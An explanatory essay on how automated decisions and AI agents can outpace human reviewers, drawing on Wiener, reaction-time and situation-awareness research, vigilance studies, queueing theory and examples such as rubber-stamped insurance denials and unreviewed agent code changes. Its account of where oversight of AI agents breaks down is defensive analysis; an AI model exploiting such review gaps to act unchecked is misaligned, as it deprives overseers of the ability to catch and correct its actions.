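# When automated decisions outrun human understanding: delayed comprehension, fatigue and the case for pacing

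## What does it mean for a machine to decide faster than people can follow?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, block a card, buy a share or sound an alarm. AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks in many steps, now also decide things like whether to delete a file or place an order. A person usually remains responsible for what the system does, and employers, customers and often the law expect that person to notice and correct its mistakes, which is possible only if the person can keep up with it.

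The worry that people cannot keep up with machines is much older than present-day AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that understanding might come only after the machine had finished its task, too late for criticism to matter. One of his examples is a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. Another is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output, whose owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier and goes bankrupt on the unsold stock.

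A machine outruns its owner whenever the consequences of its actions build up faster than the owner learns of them. As the bottle factory shows, this doesn't have to happen in milliseconds and can take half a year. Wiener also saw that an off switch does not solve the problem, because it doesn't help an owner who does not know that it is time to stop the machine. He compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they receive no signals about where their limbs are. This condition is called delayed comprehension, which means understanding an automated action too late to change the outcome.

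Susser's *Decision Time* separates four things that "speed" can mean: duration (how long one judgement takes), timing (when the system intervenes in the activity it is judging), frequency (how often it judges) and lived time (how the speed feels to the people concerned). For a supervisor, frequency can matter more than duration. A program that takes an hour over each decision but runs in ten thousand copies produces far more to check than one that decides in a millisecond once a day.

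A hypothetical insurer's system decides 1,200 claims an hour. This is its decision throughput, the number of decisions a system produces per unit of time. Review capacity is the number of decisions that the available people can check properly in the same time. If a reviewer needs two minutes to read a claim, compare it with the policy and judge whether the system got it right, one reviewer can check 30 claims an hour, or 2.5% of the total. Checking every claim would take 40 reviewers working without breaks.

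The insurer's reviewer could understand any of these claims, but 97.5% of them go unread because there are too many to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI systems that do research pose the same problem, because the volume of their output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too hard for experts to understand.

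Reading 2.5% of claims is enough to estimate how often the system errs, given a few weeks, but it is almost no help to any particular claimant. Suppose the system gets one claim in a hundred wrong, or 12 an hour. A reviewer who picks claims at random will come across a wrong one about every three hours and twenty minutes, and in that time the system will have issued about 40 wrong decisions.

### Approving, watching and finding out afterwards

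How much the mismatch matters depends on the person's role in the decision. The debate about robotic weapons has common terms for these roles. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) calls a weapon "human-in-the-loop" if it can select targets and use force only on a human command, "human-on-the-loop" if it does so under an operator who can override it, and "human-out-of-the-loop" if it does so without human input. Writers on AI now often use "human in the loop" more loosely, for almost any human involvement.

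At the insurer, a reviewer in the loop must approve each decision before the system pays or refuses a claim. A reviewer on the loop watches decisions go out and can stop one of them or the whole system. If nobody is in or on the loop, the insurer learns what happened afterwards, from a complaint or the quarterly audit. It can then repay the claimant and change the rules.

Higher speed causes different problems for the approver and the watcher. The machine has to wait for an approver, so the approver delays the whole process. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expects this in its own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes its prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Because the machine does not wait for a watcher, what matters is the interval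 between the decision and its effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy regulator, calls this interval the "critical window" in a passage quoted in Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*. If the insurer's refusals take effect within three seconds, the watcher has almost no time to act, since merely grasping the situation takes longer than that. Human Rights Watch accounted for such cases by counting a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous where the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

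A person's job title is therefore weak evidence that they control a decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. At one level the user is an "approver", consulted only when the agent fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission, and the paper lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more useful test. Reviewers must have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change the result. If any of these is missing, their approval is little more than a formality.

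Whether a person really reviews an automated decision can matter legally. Under UK data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", according to *Humans in the lead* (2026) from LOTI, a London body that advises on public-sector technology. If a decision is solely automated and its effects are serious enough, the person concerned gains rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. An insurer could therefore benefit from passing off a three-second click as a review. LOTI holds that review must be more than a token gesture.

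### Three failures at one insurer

The insurer can lose oversight in at least three ways, though people often describe them all as a single problem, "loss of oversight". A fix for one may do nothing for another.

Suppose the insurer has all 40 reviewers, but the system's refusals take effect at once. Every claim gets its two minutes of attention, but every refusal reaches the claimant before anybody has read it. The review comes too late, and hiring another 40 people would not help, because reading a claim would still take two minutes and refusing it would still take none. The insurer has to hold refusals back until someone has read them, make them easy to reverse, or decide beforehand what the system may do alone (it might pay small claims but never refuse one). Understanding can also lag over a longer period, which is closer to the bottle factory case. Each refusal may look reasonable by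 itself, and only after a month does somebody notice that the system refuses nearly every claim from one clinic. Reading each claim promptly would not necessarily reveal this pattern any sooner.

If the insurer instead holds every decision until its one reviewer has checked it, no claim is refused unread, but a backlog grows by 1,170 claims an hour. At the end of an eight-hour day it contains 9,360 claims, which would take 312 hours to read. The reviewer understands each claim in time to change the result, but reaches too few. In this case, adding staff helps, and so does sending the reviewer fewer claims. A 2026 checklist from the EDPS recommends oversight in proportion to risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures for high-risk processing and lighter ones elsewhere. A single reviewer can cope if somewhat fewer than one claim in forty needs human review. The margin is necessary because claims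 arrive unevenly, and a queue with no spare capacity keeps growing. The weak point is the sorting, because nobody reads a high-risk claim that is wrongly classed as low-risk.

In the final case, the insurer tells its one reviewer to clear the pile every hour. The reviewer has three seconds for each claim and clicks "approve" 1,200 times. The insurer's records show that a person approved each decision before it took effect and that no claims are waiting, but nobody has checked the decisions.

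Something close to this has happened at the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum from internal documents, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months through a system that let them do so without opening the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. At the invented reviewer's pace of two minutes per claim, that would have taken 2,000 hours, far more than the 744 hours in a 31-day month. Two members of Cigna's health plans sued, alleging, as The Hospitalist reported, that the company had failed to give claims the thorough and fair review that California's rules require. Cigna replied that it uses technology to verify coding.

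On that account, the doctors need not have been tired or careless, since the company had built a process in which reading was unnecessary. With AI agents, the more familiar explanation is fading attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one request after another until they stop looking closely. In either case, extra time alone doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer given two minutes can still click after three seconds. The insurer would have to find out whether reviewers are reading the claims, for instance by planting some with known errors and counting how many they catch, and it would have to stop rewarding reviewers for the number they clear.

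*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its account of how automating AI research could widen an "oversight gap". It separates the capacity for oversight from the level of oversight that people actually achieve. A laboratory can have plenty of qualified staff and still achieve little oversight if they give coding agents instructions and never look at what the agents do.

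One of these failures can also lead to another. If an insurer holds its refusals until staff approve them, so that review no longer comes too late, a backlog builds up. If it then presses staff to clear the backlog, they approve refusals without reading them, which is the hardest of the three failures to detect because the paperwork looks in order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, groups excessive load and fading scrutiny together as "oversight saturation", but it proposes different controls for each of the three failures. Against overload, it recommends a maximum sustainable load per reviewer; if the work exceeds it, the organisation must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. For actions that have already begun,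 reviewers need the authority to stop an agent and roll back what it has done.

Adding delay and pausing agents are forms of pacing, which means deliberately slowing, limiting, grouping or synchronising decisions so that people can understand them in time. Here the term refers to the speed of decisions in deployed systems, not to the 2026 calls to slow the development of frontier AI. The insurer could release its refusals twice a day instead of continuously, or cap their number at what its staff can read. If it relied on slowing alone, the system would have to drop below 30 claims an hour for one reviewer to check everything, losing more than 97% of its throughput.

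### The "tempo gap"

Camden and Dubois (2026), two executives at the consultancy EY, wrote in Fortune that the main difficulty most companies have with AI is tempo, though the companies think it is adoption. They define the "tempo gap" as the point where machine speed begins to outpace human comprehension. Most of their examples involve customers, such as an airline's system that rebooks a traveller who is still comparing flights, or an applicant who moves through a financial form too quickly to take in the terms.

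A longer article from EY, based on a conversation with two MIT professors, gives the reasoning. People notice details, interpret them and weigh the consequences before they act. When a system moves on before they have finished, they end up reacting to steps already taken. Their comprehension, trust and sense of agency (the feeling of directing events) weaken. Some users stop evaluating the results and assume that the system is right. The article's remedy is "intelligent friction": a short summary, an explanation of what the system is about to do, or a request for confirmation when the stakes are high.

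This is sensible design advice, and it includes the people affected by a decision, whom discussions of reviewers tend to leave out, but it is too broad as a diagnosis. The rebooked traveller understands too late, whereas the loan applicant agrees without reading, and a pause that helps the first may do nothing for the second. The two texts also differ slightly on the remedy. In Fortune, Camden and Dubois recommend sometimes slowing an interaction just enough for judgement to catch up, while the longer article says that intelligent friction is not delay and that the aim is not to slow the system down.

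The argument also has little measurement behind it. The Fortune piece is based on its authors' work with clients and reports no survey or test of what anyone understood. EY cites one MIT study, in which an AI writing tool highlighted passages that might contain gaps or errors and users noticed problems they would otherwise have missed. EY gives no figures for the errors caught or the time added. As described, the study tested highlighting, not speed, so it lends some support to the remedy but none to the claim that speed itself weakens comprehension.

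## How long does a person need to understand what is happening?

A person asked to press a button when a lamp lights up takes about a fifth of a second to respond. Psychologists call this simple reaction time, and deliberate responses hardly get faster, because the person already knows what will happen and what to do. A supervisor of an automated system rarely knows both in advance. They must notice that something has changed, understand what it means and choose a response, and choosing is usually the quickest step.

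In 1952 the psychologist William Edmund Hick measured how long choosing takes. His participants faced between two and ten lamps, which lit up in random order, and pressed the key belonging to the lit one. More lamps made them slower, but by less and less: going from four lamps to eight cost no more time than going from two to four. Reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options, a regularity now known as Hick's law. In a common form it reads

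T = a + b × log₂(n)

where n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time needed to see the signal and move a finger, and b is the cost of each doubling. The logarithm also gives the information in the choice, in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later and found that people gained information at a steady rate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts that rate at about 5 bits per second, so each bit takes 0.2 seconds. If a, the fixed part of the reaction time, is also 0.2 seconds, a choice between two keys takes 0.4 seconds, a choice among eight takes 0.8 and a choice among 32 takes 1.2.

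Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. Hick's law, which relates the time a choice takes to the number of options, implies that this is long enough to pick one of 32 buttons, but nobody could read a patient's file in that time. The law applies to people who already know which button goes with which signal, whereas most of a reviewer's work is finding out what the case involves.

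Expectation also affects response time. If one of two lamps lights up nine times out of ten instead of half the time, the average uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and people respond faster on average because they are ready for the common lamp. A reviewer is in much the same position when "approve" is nearly always the right answer.

Doing two tasks at once causes a further delay, which psychologists call the psychological refractory period. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on human limits that designers might build into machines, lists it among the main bottlenecks in human information processing. The usual explanation is that people can perceive two signals at the same time but can only choose one response at a time. Suppose that perceiving a signal takes 0.1 seconds, choosing a response takes 0.2 and moving takes 0.1, so a single response takes 0.4 seconds. A second signal arrives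 0.05 seconds after the first. The person has perceived it by 0.15 seconds but can't start choosing a response to it until 0.3, when the first choice is finished. The second response therefore comes 0.55 seconds after its signal instead of 0.4. Zheng and Meister accept that some central stage handles tasks one at a time, but they find no convincing explanation of what in the brain makes it do so.

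### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements of this kind from most of a century of research and concluded that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is 10 keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister also told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

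People process information at similar rates in very different activities. A champion who inspects a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded has taken in one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds works out at 17.7 bits per second. The senses gather about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister regard many of their numbers as rough estimates, probably right to within a factor of two, but an error of that size matters little when the rates differ by a factor of a hundred million.

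*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries far more information. Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Reviewing an automated decision is a conscious task, so the objection hardly applies to it.

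A more serious problem with applying the figure to oversight is that it does not measure comprehension. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate is the amount of uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. The typist's understanding doesn't count either. A typist can copy a contract at full speed without being able to say afterwards who owes money to whom.

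If the insurer's reviewer studies a claim for two minutes and then presses one of two buttons, the reviewer has produced at most one bit in 120 seconds. Clicking every 1.2 seconds without reading can produce up to 100 times as much in the same time, so this measure can rate careless reviewing above careful reviewing.

Reading speeds are more useful, although they too measure letters rather than ideas. Zheng and Meister give 28 to 45 characters per second for ordinary reading. Speed readers reach about 60, but they understand less. At the ordinary rate, reading a 500-word claim file once takes 56 to 89 seconds, not including the time the reviewer needs to compare it with anything else.

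### What situation awareness means

Research on pilots and control-room operators offers a better account of understanding. In 1988 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, defined situation awareness as having three levels. Slides from her company, SA Technologies, describe level 1 as perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, level 2 as comprehending what they mean, and level 3 as projecting what they will do soon. A driver at level 1 has seen a van in the mirror. At level 2 the driver realises that the van is getting closer and rules out a lane change, and at level 3 the driver expects it to be alongside in three seconds.

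The slides also list poor situation awareness as a major cause of 88% of the accidents involving human error in a review of major airlines from 1989 to 1992. Such figures deserve caution because investigators who know how a flight ended can describe almost any mistake as a failure to notice or understand something. Experiments are better evidence because the researcher can stop the task without warning, blank the screens and ask people what was happening.

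In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) asked participants to choose routes in a car-navigation task. Some had no help, while others used an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. For some, the system only gave advice. For others, it acted with their consent, acted unless they objected, or decided everything. Then the system failed and everyone had to choose alone.

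People who had worked with the automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand throughout, and the slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They could still report the basic facts of the situation, but they understood less well what those facts meant for their goal. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. Someone watching a system choose a route does not have to work out why the route is a good one. A supervisor who can read out every number on the screen may therefore still be unready to take over.

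Later studies found mixed effects of automation on awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and assigned different parts to the machine. People had higher situation awareness when the machine chose the option, but recovered less well from failures when it carried out the actions. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that higher automation improved routine performance but worsened both awareness and performance after a failure, especially when the machine chose the action as well as analysing information. On balance, this evidence supports Endsley and Kiris, but the effect depends on which part of the work people give up.

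### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured how long people take to resume control far more often in automated driving than in any office system. Typically, a driver in a simulator reads or plays a game while the car drives itself, until an alarm or an obstacle requires the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 520 average take-over times from 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time runs from the request or the critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

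Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but averages for particular conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread reflects how much time the drivers had. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown averaged almost 20 seconds, while drivers told to brake at a red stop sign took less than one. In studies that compared conditions directly, a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds and holding a device such as a phone added 1.33. Drivers taking over for the second time were a second faster than on their first attempt.

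A short take-over time does not necessarily mean a safe take-over. Zhang and colleagues point out that quick responses tend to occur in dangerous situations and can involve violent braking or steering. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. The averages also leave out anyone who never reacted, which makes drivers look faster than they were. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

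A driver can take over without understanding the traffic. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites an earlier simulator study in which drivers looked up from their other task after 0.5 seconds and put their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but checked the mirrors for what was behind them only after about 3 seconds.

To measure how long people need to understand the traffic around them, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. Each clip lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a map of the road and marked whether each was going slower than, faster than or at the same speed as their own. Three seconds was enough to get the lanes right. Participants' estimates of the number of cars stopped improving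 significantly after about 7 seconds, and their placement of the cars after about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

The eye-tracking data suggest why people took so long to judge the cars' speed. They first glanced rapidly between the mirrors and the road to find the cars, and only then could they follow individual cars long enough to see how fast they were moving. How difficult or rushed people found the task did not reliably predict how well they did.

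Drivers would probably need longer than this in a real take-over. The participants came from an engineering university, were alert, had no phone to put down and knew that a test was coming. The experiment also dealt mostly with level 1, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because participants did not have to say which cars mattered, though relative speed bears on level 3 because it helps a driver predict where a car will be. The experiment found no significant improvement after 12 seconds, but with so few participants it could have missed a small one.

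Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, came closer to measuring comprehension by testing whether drivers anticipated a hazard they could not yet see, such as a pedestrian who might step out. They gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds of warning. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hazard as well as people who had been driving all along. That is roughly three times the average take-over time in the meta-analysis.

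A more complete picture of the traffic doesn't guarantee a better decision, however. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, repeated the clip experiment with 32 people, adding an imminent crash to some clips and asking whether they would brake or swerve. The hazard barely changed how accurately people reconstructed the scene, except in the one-second clips. That accuracy was only weakly to moderately related to whether they chose the right manoeuvre. A driver about to hit a stationary car needs to know whether the next lane is free and can ignore most of the rest of the scene.

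### Waiting for something to go wrong

Take-over studies usually begin with a signal that tells the driver to act. Someone watching a system for mistakes may get no signal and has to stay attentive through long periods in which nothing happens. Norman Mackworth studied this problem in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing submarines. For two hours, his participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. Unlike a weakening response to repeated alarms, it arises when almost nothing happens.

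Researchers have argued about the cause ever since. Some think watching is hard work that drains a limited mental resource, while others think it is so dull that attention drifts. They also disagree about what declines. A watcher who reports fewer signals may have lost sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell signals from background noise, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. In a review in *Psychological Review*, Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many apparent losses of sensitivity were an artefact of how it is calculated. In many vigilance tasks, people give almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become more cautious, they report fewer real signals but their false alarm rate can hardly fall, so the standard calculation shows a drop in sensitivity even when only their caution has changed.

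McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared how 99 young adults judged weak and strong signals at the start and end of a watch. By the end, people were more cautious about reporting a signal, less sensitive to signals, and more prone to lapses in which they missed even obvious ones. The loss of sensitivity was real, so the artefact is not the whole explanation. Employers need different measures for these different causes. Planting extra signals may counter caution, since it makes a real one seem more likely, but someone whose mind has wandered probably needs a break or a different task.

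### Acting on an alert without keeping track

An alert shortens this wait, but people need time to hear and interpret it. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested how people understand spoken alerts from an AI assistant when they have only seconds to act. They recruited 120 people online and kept 114 after excluding poor-quality data. Participants monitored four delivery drones on a screen of 24 numbers that changed every 2.25 seconds. In each 17-second scene, three or four of the numbers entered a critical range, and participants had to click them. A briefing before each scene told participants about some of the coming problems.

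Half of the participants worked with an assistant that announced each problem in full, in the order in which the problems arose. The other half worked with an assistant that took account of the briefing. If a participant already expected the battery of drone 3 to fail, this assistant might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to announce something else. Participants with the selective assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, against 78.5% for the other group. The gap was widest in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems (86.0% against 74.5%).

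The shorter, incomplete alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for full alerts from the same assistant. After a short alert ended, people took about 0.6 seconds longer to find the right number because they had to work out which drone it referred to. They were still about half a second faster when timed from the start of the alert. Their first click after an incomplete alert was right 92.7% of the time, although the words alone would have led them to a correct number 29% of the time.

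Although one group caught more problems, both did about equally well when they later marked which numbers they believed had become critical. One participant wrote that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Das and colleagues cannot tell whether people never formed an overall picture of the scene or formed one and lost it before they were questioned. Either way, a supervisor can respond correctly to a series of alerts and still be unable to brief a colleague or explain what happened.

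Factors other than shorter wording may explain the extra catches. The selective assistant also chose different problems to mention and saved speaking time for late ones. It announced 83% of those late problems, while the other assistant had run out of speaking time and announced none. It also had exact information about what each person had read in the briefing. An assistant at work would have to guess, and a wrong guess could produce an alert the user can't understand.

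### From the laboratory to the control room

Experience improves perception, but even professionals miss subtle things when they have only a glance. Lu and colleagues found that people who drove more often reconstructed positions and speeds more accurately. They also cite a study of radiologists who saw X-ray images for only a quarter of a second. The radiologists detected 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones, which would be impossible for a layperson. With unlimited time, they found 98% of the obvious cancers and 74% of the subtle ones.

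Practice helps less with events that almost never happen. Drivers in the meta-analysis responded one second faster on their second take-over than on their first, usually within the same experiment. A professional may meet a particular failure only once in a career, so the slower first response is the better guide. Even that may underestimate the time a professional needs, because laboratory participants know they are being tested and expect something to go wrong.

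The loss of awareness under automation may not fully carry over to trained staff either. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the usual trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure among professional operators in a nuclear control-room simulator, but did not find it. Those operators had crews, procedures and years of training, which students in an hour-long experiment lack. One study in one industry does not overturn the laboratory results, but it is a reason to test them on experts before applying them to experts.

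The specific times measured in driving studies are the findings that apply least well to other kinds of decision. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators may show correctly what makes drivers slower or faster even where the times are wrong for real roads. A motorway scene contains a few moving objects, and every driver already knows why a closing car matters. Someone checking an insurance claim or a change to a program has to discover which facts are relevant, and may need to read documents that can't be taken in at a glance. We can't work out how long that should take from a 7-second or 20-second driving result. To find out whether two minutes is enough, an insurer would have to give its own reviewers claims with known errors and count how many they catch in one, two and five minutes.

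## What happens when decisions arrive faster than reviewers can check them?

Queues become long well before claims arrive faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose the insurer has run that test and found that two minutes per claim is enough on average, so one reviewer can check 30 claims an hour. If the reviewer received 29 an hour, in the long run about 28 claims would be waiting at any moment, and each would wait almost an hour.

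The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang founded queueing theory in the early twentieth century to work out how many lines a telephone exchange needed. For a single reviewer, the simplest model needs only the arrival rate λ (claims coming in per hour) and the service rate μ (claims the reviewer can check per hour). Dividing λ by μ gives the utilisation ρ, the share of time the reviewer is busy. If claims arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, the mean wait before a review begins is

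W = ρ / (μ − λ)

In an exponential distribution, short reviews are common and long ones are rare. If the mean is two minutes, about 63% of reviews take less than two minutes and about 5% take more than six.

| Claims arriving per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Mean number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 3 |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 8 |
| 29.4 | 98% | 98 minutes | 48 |
| 30 or more | 100% or more | no stable level | no stable level |

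Waits grow so steeply because a reviewer can't save up idle time. Ten quiet minutes in the morning don't help when ten extra claims arrive at once in the afternoon, because only spare capacity can clear them. At 24 arrivals an hour, the reviewer can handle six more claims an hour and clears the extra ten in 100 minutes. At 29.4 arrivals an hour, clearing them takes nearly 17 hours, and more bursts will come in that time. These waits are long-run averages, and a queue at 98% utilisation would need weeks of continuous running to reach its average, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty tray would see shorter waits.

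How much a wait matters depends on how long the decision can still be undone. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, calls this period the reversibility window and argues that human oversight is ineffective when the expected wait exceeds it. Some decisions can wait too long even when the expected wait is within the window. If the insurer can withdraw a refusal harmlessly for 15 minutes and the mean wait is 8 minutes, about 18% of claims would still wait longer than 15. Two reviewers who share a queue of 48 claims an hour are as busy as one who receives 24, but the mean wait falls from 8 minutes to less than 4, because a claim waits only when both are occupied.

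### How faster work can lengthen the queue

Review times in a real office need not follow an exponential distribution. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a classical result for a single queue with random arrivals, allows for any distribution:

W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

Here m is the mean time a task takes, and c² measures how much that time varies (the variance divided by the square of the mean). When task times are exponentially distributed, c² is 1 and the formula reduces to the simpler one. If every claim took exactly two minutes, c² would be 0 and every wait in the table would halve. Variation lengthens waits because a new task is more likely to arrive during a long task than a short one.

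Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use this formula to explain how an AI tool can save time on the average task and still make people wait longer. In their example, a task done by hand takes an hour on average, and the time varies little (c² is 0.10). With the tool, AI drafts the work and a person checks it for half an hour. In 15% of cases an error escapes the check, and the same team later spends an average of 2 hours 20 minutes repairing it. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises to 1.25.

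When tasks arrive at a rate of 0.5 an hour, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the wait is shorter with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it is almost 5 hours by hand and about 3 with AI, because a nearly overloaded team gains more from less average work per task than it loses from more variation. Bartolucci and Vivo call it the "variance wedge" when mean effort falls but waiting rises.

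The numbers are illustrative, and the effect in this example is fragile. Counting both the wait and the work, a task takes about 93 minutes either way. The calculation also treats the check and the repair as one continuous job, but a real repair often comes back days later as a separate one. If the two jobs queue separately, the same formula gives a wait of about 33 minutes for each, no longer than by hand, although a task that comes back has to wait twice. The wedge is therefore most plausible where reviewers have to fix problems as soon as they find them.

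A more robust result is that AI can help an overloaded team keep up only if checking plus expected repairs take less human time, on average, than doing the task by hand. In the example, a team that can handle one task an hour by hand but receives 1.1 must send at least 61% of its tasks through the AI route to stop the backlog growing. Above roughly 1.18 tasks an hour, the backlog grows even if every task goes through AI. Employers can easily misjudge the time saved if someone else does the repairs. An insurer will overestimate its gain if it counts the minutes its reviewers save but not the hours its appeals department spends on wrongful refusals.

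### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that skimping on checks can be a reasoned response to a long queue. Suppose a reviewer glances at an AI draft and puts the chance of an error at π. An error that escapes costs K, and κ measures how quickly checking removes the risk, so an hour of checking starts out worth κ × K × π. Checking also delays everything else in the queue, at a cost of θ per hour. The reviewer should therefore check a draft only if

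π > θ / (κ × K)

A longer queue raises θ, so reviewers let more drafts through unread. They also spend less time on the drafts that still qualify for review, because they find less with each additional minute of checking.

In one of the paper's examples, tasks arrive at the same rate as before but more of them are risky. The risky drafts need more checking, which lengthens the queue, and the error risk at which a draft gets checked rises from about 11% to 33%. By the paper's formula, a draft with a 40% chance of error drops from about 40 minutes of checking to 6, and one with a 20% chance drops from 19 minutes to none.

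Whether this is reasonable depends on what K includes. A reviewer who counts only the trouble an error causes the insurer will let through refusals that the claimant would want someone to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, by which time each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests. Within months of the announcement, software was reviewing a larger share of the requests than people were, and more of the human reviews were approvals without comment.

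The company handled the extra requests by shifting review from people to software. Reversals and later fixes of merged changes stayed flat, which might mean that the automated reviewers did the job well or that the changes people skipped were mostly harmless. It might also mean that nobody had found the errors yet.

Developers on the code-hosting site GitHub seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. These comparisons are observational, but they fit selective checking better than indiscriminate neglect.

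### When should a case go to a person?

An organisation can also set the risk threshold for human review itself instead of leaving it to each reviewer. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a system that scores each incoming case for risk, then either decides it or sends it to a human queue. If the software decides, the expected cost of an error rises with the score. If a person decides, the organisation bears the cost of the review and of the delay to later cases. That delay costs more when the queue is long, so the threshold should rise with the backlog, and the software may decide a borderline case that would have gone to a reviewer when the queue was shorter.

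The software can also become less reliable, for instance when fraudsters change their methods. The same score then carries a greater chance of error, which is a reason to send people more cases now. But many more cases will soon need review, so there is also reason to save capacity for them. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold should fall, but their proof assumes that immediate risk rises by more than the value of free capacity. They consider this typical of fraud and healthcare, where missing a case does far more harm than delaying one.

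One paper simulated a content-moderation team that received ten posts a minute and had five reviewers who could each handle 1.2 (the paper puts their total capacity at 7.5 a minute, but it is 6). The severe error rate was 2.5% when the threshold for sending posts to reviewers adjusted to both backlog and reliability, 4.7% when it adjusted to backlog alone, and 40.9% when it was fixed. However, the fixed threshold looks like a weak baseline. It left an average of only 0.22 posts in the human queue, so it hardly used the reviewers, and a lower one would probably have done much better.

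Adjusting the threshold cannot make up for having too few reviewers. Wang and Rachev suppose that the organisation limits the risk it will accept from automated decisions, so cases above a certain score must go to a person. If these cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, averaged over good and bad periods, either the queue grows indefinitely or the organisation exceeds its own risk limit.

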